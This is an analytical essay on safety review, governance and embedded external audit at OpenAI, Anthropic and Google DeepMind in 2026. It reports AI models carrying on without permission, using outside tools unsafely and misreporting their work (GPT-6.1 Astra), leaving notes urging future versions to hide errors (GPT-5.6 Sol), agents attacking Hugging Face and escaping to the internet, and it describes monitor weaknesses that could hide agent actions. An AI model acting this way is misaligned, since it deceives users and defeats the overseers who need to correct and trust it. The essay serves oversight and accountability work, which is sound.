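OpenAI went beyond the release decision in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, arguing on 28 September 2026 that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Ideally the documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". It doubted that safety cases could be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unpredicted behaviour.

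The documents should cover how training discourages misbehaviour, how sandboxes contain the model and how monitors watch it. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that OpenAI wants training to pause automatically if nobody answers a priority alert in time, and wants plans for pausing every affected run when a new problem undermines the safety case. Such plans would make the safety case work like an operating limit, since a newly discovered hole in a sandbox could stop training even if no model had used it.

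The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines leave out internal and external deployment, which is the opposite gap to the one Feakins and colleagues complain about. The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thought the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried them out fully, but doubted that they would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced model. He objected that a list of known risks may leave out the one that matters, and that an attempt at misbehaviour should count as an incident even if a control stops it. The depot has the same problem when it counts spills but not the times the trip prevented one.

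The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) dates the restart of training to 1 October, three days after OpenAI published the guidelines. Feakins and colleagues want work on a safety case to begin before the system exists, and three days is too little time to build one. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release.

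## Internal review at AI developers

The protection OpenAI's new safety reviews offer depends on who conducts them and what happens when a reviewer objects. In an oil company, the reviewers would be experts from outside the refinery. An AI developer has no comparable separate sites, so its reviewers are mostly senior staff, with a board-level committee above them.

### Who reviews what

OpenAI's main reviewer is the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments. The group receives reports on what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. It also approves the threat models (accounts of how an AI model could lead to severe harm) that OpenAI uses to set its High and Critical thresholds. According to OpenAI, the group can recommend a release, more tests or stronger protections.

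Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the group only advises, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its recommendations. In November 2026, OpenAI wrote that the decisions in its safety reviews "may be reviewed" with the group, which suggests that the group does not review all of them.

The Safety and Security Committee, which is above OpenAI's leadership, has overseen major releases since 2024, according to OpenAI (2025). It belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

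Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the counterpart of OpenAI's framework. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. Under the 2025 version of the policy, the officer and the chief executive together decided whether a model had reached a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. The officer therefore had more formal power than OpenAI's advisory group.

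Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect and remove some of its directors. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The board and the Trust must approve the report if Anthropic's decision to go ahead rests partly on marginal risk, meaning the risk its models add to what competitors' models already pose. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve Anthropic's choice of reviewer (Anthropic, 2026).

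When a Google DeepMind model reaches an early-warning level for a dangerous capability, at least one of three councils must approve the company's plan for dealing with it, under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework. The three are the company's AGI Safety Council, its Responsibility and Safety Council, and a compliance council at Google. They seem to decide rather than advise, but Google DeepMind did not say in the framework who sits on them or what happens if they disagree.

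### Whom the reviewers answer to

Andrew Hopkins wanted safety experts in industry to have their own reporting line, separate from managers with production targets. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does not have such a line, because the company's leaders choose the group's members and receive its advice.

OpenAI has since moved its safety staff closer to research. Yeniçağ's *Yapay zeka devinde yeni sarsıntı*, a Turkish news report, describes a reorganisation in July 2026 after the head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, resigned. The safety department now reports to Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, argued that this would give safety engineers an earlier say in how OpenAI builds and launches models.

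Chen's argument resembles the one for keeping an engineer at the refinery, where she hears about problems early. But an engineer can work at the refinery and still report to headquarters. At OpenAI, the executive responsible for safety also has research to deliver, though she can stop research teams without first persuading another executive. In August, Glaese said that teams whose training work didn't yet meet OpenAI's new requirements would have to wait until it did, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

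It is less clear what happened to OpenAI's preparedness team, which assesses catastrophic risks. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded it in July, but OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also combined the two roles. Kaplan led Anthropic's science while he was its Responsible Scaling Officer, and in 2025 Shane Legg, Google DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, led its AGI Safety Council. Anthropic's trustees are probably the most independent reviewers at the three companies, but their regular briefings come from Anthropic, so they face much the same problem as BP's directors, who relied on what managers told them.

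Anthropic's employees are another check. According to Williams and Freund, staff with ordinary clearance can read the unredacted Risk Reports and report possible violations anonymously. An engineer who knows that a safeguard was off for part of the year could therefore notice if the report omitted this.

### Whether they know enough

BP's refinery managers and auditors often knew too little about process safety. AI developers have less of this problem, since their reviewers include people who helped invent the technology. Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning, was the first chair of OpenAI's board committee after it became independent of management.

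But even experts have little firm evidence to go on. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that a new model had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A refinery engineer who disagrees with a manager about a corroded pipe can measure its thickness, but an AI reviewer who disagrees with a colleague about releasing a model may have only her own judgement to rely on.

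### Whether they can stop a model

A technical authority at an oil company can block a modification by refusing to approve it. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group can't block a release this way, although the board can overrule management. A board committee can also delay a release, but this power is useful only if its members hear about a problem in time.

Under the framework, if a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This gives reviewers some help because it puts the burden on the people who want to continue. But OpenAI also writes the standard, so it decides what will end the halt.

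OpenAI first applied this rule to Astra, while it was rewriting the framework itself. It paused much of the related work in August, confirmed the Critical designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, and began releasing the model with stronger safeguards two days later. The rule held up valuable work for several weeks, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether the pause ended because the safeguards were good enough or because OpenAI wanted to go ahead.

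Stopping a model also takes time. OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the training run after its monitoring flagged the model that had reached the internet on 20 September, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI has since built Control Room, a system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order without relying on each team to build its own off switch, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* from the Chinese technology site IT之家. The system still depends on someone with the authority to give the order being willing to give it.

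### What happens to findings

In industry, a finding gets an owner, a deadline and a check that the repair worked. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how it meets Californian and European rules, covers part of this process. OpenAI promises to assess the framework at least once a year and to draw up a repair plan if it finds it has not followed the European code. It also promises to record why it considers a model's remaining risk acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning. A depot's equivalent would be a note that the overfill alarm is set correctly only up to a certain filling rate.

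The framework doesn't commit OpenAI to publishing what these assessments find, and it names nobody to check that the repairs worked.

Anthropic published a review of its own first year under the RSP in October 2024. Anthropic listed four shortfalls, all of which it thought posed minimal risk:

- It had finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It had replaced some of the specified tests of a model's ability to work alone without updating the policy.
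- Some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full ability.
- The tests in one area were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic responded to the third shortfall by tracking such gaps. It changed or clarified the policy in response to the other three. It also lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that rushing lowered their quality.

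This may be a sensible trade-off, but an auditor would worry about a depot that missed its yearly trip test and then switched to testing every two years. At the growth rate assumed earlier, the length of tasks a model can do increases about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. A better test run every six months can still miss a dangerous model that a weaker test would have caught in the third month.

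An outside reviewer now checks once a year whether Anthropic has kept its main procedural commitments. BP's audits also focused on compliance and didn't establish whether the required systems worked.

### Schuett's two proposals

Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI thinks AI companies should adopt more practices from other industries. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) adapts the Three Lines Model to AI companies.

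His first line consists of research leads and product managers, up to the executive in charge of research or products. He advises against splitting final responsibility among several executives, since each may then leave it to the others. The second line is a risk management team under a chief risk officer, together with the legal and compliance team. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board.

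Schuett would generally not give second-line duties to technical safety, ethics or policy teams, because they rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. OpenAI does nearly the opposite and puts its safety leaders on the advisory group. A risk manager from a bank would be used to challenging colleagues, but might not notice that a test of a model's biological knowledge was too easy. A safety researcher would be more likely to notice, but might be less used to checking whether people followed the procedure. Training safety researchers to make such checks seems easier than teaching risk managers enough about AI, though a company could hire both.

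He also reports the main criticisms of the model. People in the first line profit from taking risks. The second line is often too close to them and may see only what they choose to show it. Several layers of checking can also create a false sense of security. Even so, in a 2015 survey of internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

There is little evidence that the three lines of defense model works, and Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The evidence on internal audit alone is a little better, and includes a survey of 37 heads of internal audit at multinational companies in Germany. Managers of business units that had been audited perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units at the same company. However, perceived risk may fall after an audit even if actual risk does not.

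In a later article on internal audit, Schuett suggests that auditors look at which dangerous abilities a developer tests for and which it leaves out. They could try to predict later test results from earlier ones to see how far to trust the tests. They could sit in when staff discuss test results and challenge optimistic readings. To find out whether the company follows its own safety framework, they would attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. At Anthropic, such an auditor might have asked when anyone last sent a test request through the contractors' platform, where the classifiers were off for eleven months.

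The auditors would also give the board information that doesn't come through the chief executive. Schuett's example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the directors dismissed Sam Altman, reportedly because they felt he had withheld information and even lied to them. Altman soon returned, and some directors had to resign. Schuett doesn't claim that an internal audit team would have changed the outcome. He thinks employees who see misconduct would also find such a team easier to approach, since it is independent of management but still has access to confidential material.

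He concedes that internal audit has three limits. First, it slows decisions down. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would probably have found flaws that added weeks or months. Second, senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are independent on paper, which is why he also wants external auditors. Third, few people know both auditing and AI, and the methods they would need don't exist yet and may soon be out of date once they do.

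The shortage of qualified people may be the most serious limit, because a weak audit team would reassure the board while finding few problems. Google DeepMind has an advantage because its parent company, Alphabet, already has an internal audit department. Schuett found that such departments at large technology companies often neglected AI's risks to society, but adding AI specialists to an existing department should be easier than creating a new one.

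### Roles in the European code

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025 and signed by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, divides roles much as Schuett does. A company is presumed to meet this part of the code if it assigns four responsibilities as follows, though it may choose another arrangement that suits its structure.

| Responsibility | Who should hold it | Closest line |
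|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A board committee or an independent council | None, since the board is above the lines |
| Ownership | The executives in charge of research or products | First |
| Support and monitoring | An executive who is not in charge of research or products | Second |
| Assurance | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside help where appropriate | Third |

The third row is a problem for OpenAI if Glaese holds that role, because she is responsible for both research and safety. OpenAI may have given the role to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer, but its governance framework doesn't name anyone. For oversight, OpenAI relies on the board of its Irish subsidiary, which is the official provider of its models in the EU. The directors would need good information from California to oversee risks in models that staff elsewhere design, train and test. The White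 House accord of September 2026 also provides for a board committee.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic used to describe its RSP as a commitment not to train or release models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed this commitment.

Williams and Freund give Anthropic's two main reasons. If it stopped while its competitors continued, less careful companies might take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. Vale had a similar incentive at Brumadinho, where an honest finding would have closed the mine.

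Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, but some of the stronger measures it had promised to take itself, such as security good enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, are now only recommendations for the whole industry. It also publishes a roadmap of nonbinding safety goals.

The old pledge was weaker than it looked, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. If the company couldn't put the required safeguards in place at once, its 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Williams and Freund already thought Anthropic was unlikely ever to pause. They disliked version 3.0 at first but came to prefer it, because they think honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

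That is a good argument for telling the public the truth, but the change still weakened Anthropic's internal reviewers. Under the old policy, a reviewer who thought the safeguards inadequate could point to a published commitment, and her colleagues had to justify an exception. Now she has to persuade them that the benefits of stopping outweigh the drawbacks. In version 3.1, Anthropic clarified that it can still pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but that helps her only if the people in charge already agree with her.

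The rules on marginal risk make her job even harder. Suppose five developers each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe, for a total of 2.5%. Each can truthfully say that stopping alone would reduce the total only to 2%, so all five continue. Anthropic requires the board and the Trust to approve such reasoning. This is valuable because it applies when a company is most tempted to blame its competitors, but the directors and trustees would hear the same argument about falling behind.

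Anthropic's board must approve changes to the policy, so it presumably accepted that argument in February. A reviewer whose power comes from a company's voluntary policy can lose that power if the company decides the policy is too burdensome. Two months later, Anthropic gave the Trust its new powers over outside reviews. These powers increase scrutiny but don't replace the commitment to stop.

### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

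On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had, after internal tests, dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. According to Mint's account of the report, the model was less likely than before to give up on difficult tasks, but it sometimes carried on without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who had taken over as head of safety systems after Heidecke left, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

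GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, which called the decision to scrap the launch a rare case of a major developer shelving a model on safety grounds. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that OpenAI planned to investigate what had gone wrong and keep improving the underlying model.

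Test results clearly affected this release, even though the model had improved in ways that customers would pay for. These reports don't say whether the Safety Advisory Group recommended the decision, management reached it alone, or the board committee stepped in. Jain's public explanation suggests that her department at least had influence.

OpenAI also had less to lose than usual by stopping. It had begun to release GPT-6 Astra less than four weeks earlier, so it still had a strong model to sell. Businesses don't want a model that misreports its work, so the safety problem was also a commercial one. OpenAI was under heavy scrutiny after its agents' attack on Hugging Face and the incident of 20 September, and Altman had just backed a call to slow the development of frontier models. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so the gap in its product line lasted only weeks.

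The 11-day halt after 20 September was probably a bigger sacrifice than shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, because it stopped training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. But the halt followed a security failure that had already happened, while Astra was shelved before it reached the public, so the shelving is the better example of review before release. Neither decision shows what OpenAI would do if its reviewers objected to a model it needed to catch up with a competitor.

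## Independent audit of AI developers

OpenAI's staff know who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra and how strong the evidence was, but outsiders have to rely on press reports. An auditor with access to the company's records could check both. Before 2026, no outside evaluator had worked inside a frontier AI developer with that kind of access.

### Testing models from outside

In late 2025, outside assessors usually tested a model by sending it questions and tasks over the internet, often shortly before its release, and reported what it could do. They couldn't see how the developer had trained the model, which staff were already using it, or whether anyone read the alerts from its monitors. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defined third-party assessments as model evaluations that support or add to claims about the models' abilities and safeguards. That definition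 would not have covered an examination of OpenAI's own conduct.

Brundage and 47 co-authors reported in January 2026 that most outside assessors worked from public information and public products. Developers that shared more did so under private contracts whose terms were rarely public, and they could influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Readers often couldn't tell whether someone had softened or withheld unfavourable findings.

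The group wants auditors to examine the whole company, because a model that looks safe by itself can be dangerous if staff connect it to the wrong computers. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Several of the 48 work for organisations that assess AI models or could sell audits. They would benefit from more demand for audits, but they also know better than most people what information developers withhold.

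### The four AI Assurance Levels

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion about a model even if one has checked the evidence and the other has mostly relied on the company's word. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show this difference.

AAL-1 is an audit of a particular AI system over a limited time. Auditors see some confidential information but rely heavily on what the company gives them. Suppose an auditor asks for the results of every test of whether a model can help make weapons, and receives 40. She can read them and repeat a few of the tests, but she has to trust that the company left none out and that the model she tested is the one it will release. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-1 was the best that anyone was doing at the time, and they recommend it as the minimum for all frontier AI.

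At AAL-2, auditors get more confidential information, rely less on the company's statements and look at risks across the company. The same auditor could interview the people who ran the tests and compare the 40 results with the computer log of test runs. This would reveal the missing result unless somebody had altered the log. The group recommends AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

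Auditors take less for granted at AAL-3, and at AAL-4 they can rule out any deception by the company that would affect their conclusions. Brundage and colleagues say that neither level is technically or organisationally feasible yet, and outline research that might make them feasible.

It is hard to catch a developer that is determined to lie. Suppose a developer owns 100,000 AI chips, and its records account for 97% of the time they were available last quarter. The other 3% equals 3,000 chips running for three months. Most of that is probably repairs and idle time, but it could also hide a training run. A financial auditor who doubts a company's cash balance can write to the bank, but nobody outside the developer keeps a record of its training runs. An auditor of the developer would need measurements that the developer can't alter, a way to take them without learning its trade secrets, and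 enough expert colleagues to cover the whole organization.

Most customers probably don't need AAL-4. AAL-4 would matter more if rival developers agreed to slow down, since each would gain by secretly going faster.

### Working inside the company

Embedded evaluators usually work at the developer's offices, with access comparable to an employee's. Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The American nuclear regulator keeps at least two at each power plant, and slaughterhouses can't process animals for food unless a federal inspector is present. But those inspectors work for the government, while embedded evaluators are there at the company's invitation.

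*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven questions that a developer and its evaluators have to settle. It focuses on internal deployment, which outside tests mostly miss, and especially on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on computers with little supervision.

| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What should evaluators examine? | Monitoring of agents; agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment | At least all three |
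| How should they gather evidence? | From systems, staff and documents | From all three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long should they stay? | A fixed period; until they finish; continuously | Continuously |
| When should assessments happen? | When the developer chooses; at regular intervals; after set events; unannounced | All the time, with extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
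| What terms should apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all four in advance |
| What should evaluators publish? | Nothing; the fact of the review; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who should hear serious concerns? | Nobody in particular; a senior safety employee; the board; a government body | The senior employee, then the board, and later also government |

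To assess monitoring, evaluators would check whether the monitors cover the activity that matters, whether they detect harm, and whether a person acts on alerts in time. The last may need the most attention. Anthropic has acknowledged that it hasn't extensively evaluated the stages where its system summarises flagged activity and people review it. For permissions, evaluators would check whether agents can reach only what their tasks require. Charnock and colleagues knew of no embedded assessment that had tried this.

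The case for access is perhaps strongest for alignment. While OpenAI was training o3, the rate at which the model mentioned being tested rose from 2% to over 20%. A worrying tendency can also appear midway through training and then disappear from view if the model learns to express it more innocently. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, therefore argues that testing the finished model isn't enough to detect scheming, in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another aim. It wants outsiders to examine saved versions of the model from different stages of training, the training tasks and rewards, and the developer's response to warning signs.

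In 8% of training episodes, a configuration error at Anthropic made the model's reward depend partly on what it wrote in its private reasoning. This could teach a model to write reasoning that looks good instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. Anthropic reported the error itself. An outsider who tested only the finished model would have had little chance of finding it.

Evaluators need several kinds of evidence because each kind has gaps. Documents show what the company believes about its safeguards, and staff can explain what the documents leave out, but only a direct test shows whether a safeguard works. Charnock and colleagues want developers to grant requests for further information by default and to give a reason when they refuse.

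Continuous assessment is the most demanding of Charnock and colleagues' recommendations. A fixed visit is easier to plan, but an evaluator who discovers something odd in the last week may have to drop it. A developer that chooses when to invite evaluators may also pick a time when it expects a good result. Permanent evaluators avoid both problems, but they may grow close to the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest replacing them regularly or having colleagues who work elsewhere review their findings.

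Developers worry that evaluators might carry trade secrets to a competitor. Working on site reduces some of the risk, because evaluators can use company computers that never leave the building. Developers also worry that a written finding could end up in court. An American federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on its data breach. Developers may therefore prefer evaluators to put as little as possible in writing, which would make it harder to check later whether anyone fixed the problems.

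Charnock and colleagues would let developers remove sensitive details from a report but not findings that are merely embarrassing. Evaluators would keep editorial control and say whether the removed details affect their conclusions. The developer would publish its own response, including its reasons for rejecting any recommendation. These rules would have helped at Brumadinho, where outsiders saw a certificate of stability but not the engineers' doubts.

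Their route for serious concerns is weaker because, until governments are involved, it ends at the developer's own board, which may already have heard management's side. They accept that developers may refuse to let evaluators go to a government body while participation is voluntary, and they leave open how serious a concern has to be before it goes higher. Their evidence comes from a few short exercises, so it is not yet known whether embedded assessments reduce the number of incidents.

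### Two trials of monitoring systems

METR carried out the first embedded assessment in March 2026. One of its staff spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The evaluator found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about in what activity the monitors covered and how reliably they recognised bad behaviour. METR said that one weakness would have been very hard to notice without knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Anthropic fixed one problem in less than a day.

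The trial had limits. METR's public account doesn't mention any test of whether staff responded properly to alerts, or any formal procedure in case Anthropic refused to make repairs. The two organisations had only tentative plans for a follow-up.

With a single evaluator, there was also no way to estimate how many weaknesses remained. Two evaluators working separately could have made a rough estimate from the overlap in their findings:

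total weaknesses ≈ (number the first finds × number the second finds) ÷ number both find

If one evaluator found six weaknesses, another found five, and two were the same, the estimated total would be 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15. Together they would have found nine, leaving about six undiscovered. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate is usually too low, because both evaluators tend to find the easy weaknesses and miss the hard ones.

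METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to test its monitoring system. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they had access to internal code, documents and some technical staff between 21 July and 11 August. OpenAI staff accompanied the researchers, who worked on computers that stayed in the building. The researchers found several new weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitors.

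OpenAI received a 61-page report, but the public got only a broad summary, published on 22 October. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the researchers could not disclose on their own what it had removed. OpenAI told the researchers that it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations for a first phase of embedded assessments. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the September White House accord.

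| Assessor | Subject | Agreed scale | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves the staff it may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run | A broader review of monitoring depends on further agreement |
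| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more planned for early 2027 | It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Researchers embedded at OpenAI | The work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's assignment is the closest to an audit, because it will test four stated claims: that OpenAI's training did not encourage models to undermine their developers, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI itself found GPT-5.6 Sol had begun leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors from users, which is good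 reason to check these claims.

Apollo will see relevant code and training data, and it can query versions of models saved during training. But its access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or commercial reasons, but not because it is unfavourable.

Apollo plans two public reports under terms quoted by thezvi. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the removal affects its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so. These terms are more open than those METR and Redwood accepted in the summer, although readers may still see a conclusion without the evidence for it.

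METR can set its own priorities within the training run, using saved versions of the model, records of training and tests, and alerts from the monitors. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote to its announcement that this is narrower than the survey of misaligned behaviour METR had proposed.

Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside AI models, will help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but thezvi thinks the arrangement looks like contract work, which seems right. Goodfire may improve OpenAI's safety more than a critical report would, but a consultant who helps repair a system isn't in a good position to audit it.

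### What employee-like access would mean

On 12 September, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Six days later, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that lists what makes such an assessment credible:

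- Evaluators are independent of the developer, control what they write, and have no other significant business with it. Their pay doesn't depend on what they find.
- Developers admit several organisations with different expertise and let them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, access and terms. They can speak directly to the board, and developers can remove only a narrow range of sensitive information before publication.
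- Developers don't retaliate over unflattering findings, and evaluators' funding would survive them.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work, including private conversations with staff.

OpenAI meets the second condition well because its four assessors have quite different skills. The main dispute is over access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complains that the assessors can't read Slack, the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discuss their work. She thinks only two of the four can really talk to employees. If an employee who isn't on Apollo's approved list contacts its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

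The approved list matters even if OpenAI chooses it in good faith. Suppose 10 of 1,000 employees know about a serious problem, and the list contains 30 names picked without regard to who knows about it. The chance that at least one of the 10 is on the list is about 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or 26%. If any employee could speak to the assessors in private, a worried employee could go to them whether or not they were on the list. Under Apollo's terms, that employee would have to accept that OpenAI would know about the conversation.

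Some employees may hesitate to do that. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, reportedly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the evaluators who investigated the attack on Hugging Face. He called Altman's promise an overpromise that OpenAI wanted to "quietly walk back". Another, Mikita Balesni, said that in his last week he had watched outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and that none of his colleagues could explain why the auditors had to do this after Altman's promise. Both men have a grievance against OpenAI, but they saw the arrangements from inside.

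A different objection, from thezvi, is that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Apollo might find that a model behaved well in training without learning that staff had ignored three alerts about another model. To an outsider deciding whether to trust OpenAI, the company's conduct may matter more than any one model's behaviour.

OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, and they have a procedure for getting official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, says assessors get deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use.

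That is true by the standards of 2025, when few outsiders saw a model before it was finished, but it still isn't what Altman promised. An employee can read colleagues' messages and ask an unexpected question of whoever knows the answer, which is how people discover problems that nobody thought to include in the scope. The assessors will be better at checking OpenAI's claims than at finding problems those claims don't cover.

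Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, signed the Forum's letter in his personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted a six-week assignment with much less access than the signatories had requested. That could be a sensible first step towards better terms, but it also shows that an evaluator has little bargaining power when the developer can invite someone else.

### What Anthropic has put in place

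Amodei promised to give evaluators, on a continuing basis, desks in Anthropic's offices, company laptops, and permissions similar to those of the company's own risk assessment teams. His proposed limits on redaction resemble those of Charnock and colleagues.

Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first embedded evaluator, and Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The two companies have also run a joint business group since December 2025. Accenture therefore fails the Forum's condition that evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the developer. If it upset Anthropic, it could lose more than its auditing fee, and TÜV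 SÜD was allegedly in a similar position with Vale.

By mid-October, Anthropic had also agreed to give METR employee-level access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Anthropic had compared its evaluators to bank examiners, and Krell pointed out that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with established methods and regular staff rotation. Evaluators with access to everything an employee receives could spend most of their time reading the material.

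Krell is probably right that six people cannot do a complete audit, but they can do useful work if they choose their subjects well. METR, with one person working for three weeks, found several previously unknown weaknesses at Anthropic. However, readers might mistake a six-person team's report, which covers only what the team had time to examine, for a verdict on the whole company.

Anthropic seems to have moved closer than OpenAI to the access Altman promised. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting or funding.

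### Who pays

Random assignment and central payment made pollution auditors in Gujarat much more honest, but no AI developer has adopted anything similar. Anthropic pays Accenture itself. It has also discussed pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money. This would remove the fear of losing a client but leave the evaluators dependent on donors, who may change their priorities or have investments in AI companies.

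Some nonprofits also have rules about their staff's interests. Apollo Research bars anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluating it. This rule covers an employee who owns shares in a developer, but not a nonprofit that hopes the developer will invite it back.

Computing costs make it harder for evaluators to fund themselves. METR and Redwood needed roughly $400,000 of AI usage to analyse the records in their investigation of the attack on Hugging Face. A nonprofit that can't afford this will read fewer records, and one that accepts free usage from the developer depends on that developer for part of its budget. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Developers could go further by paying into a common fund and letting someone else choose the evaluators and set their budgets. Their rivals would have to join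 too, or the honest developers would pay for scrutiny that the others avoid.

### How few auditors there are

Suppose five developers each host six experts from each of three evaluation organisations, or 90 experts in all. If the experts are replaced every two years so that they don't grow too close to their hosts, the organisations have to find 45 new ones a year. The experts need to understand how developers train frontier models, and most people with that knowledge work for the developers.

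Excluding everyone with a past connection to a developer would therefore leave very few candidates. Charnock and colleagues prefer that evaluators disclose and manage their conflicts of interest. They also suggest a waiting period before an evaluator can join a developer, like the year that some senior American bank examiners must wait before working for a bank they supervised. But a young researcher who could earn much more at a developer may not want a job that delays the move.

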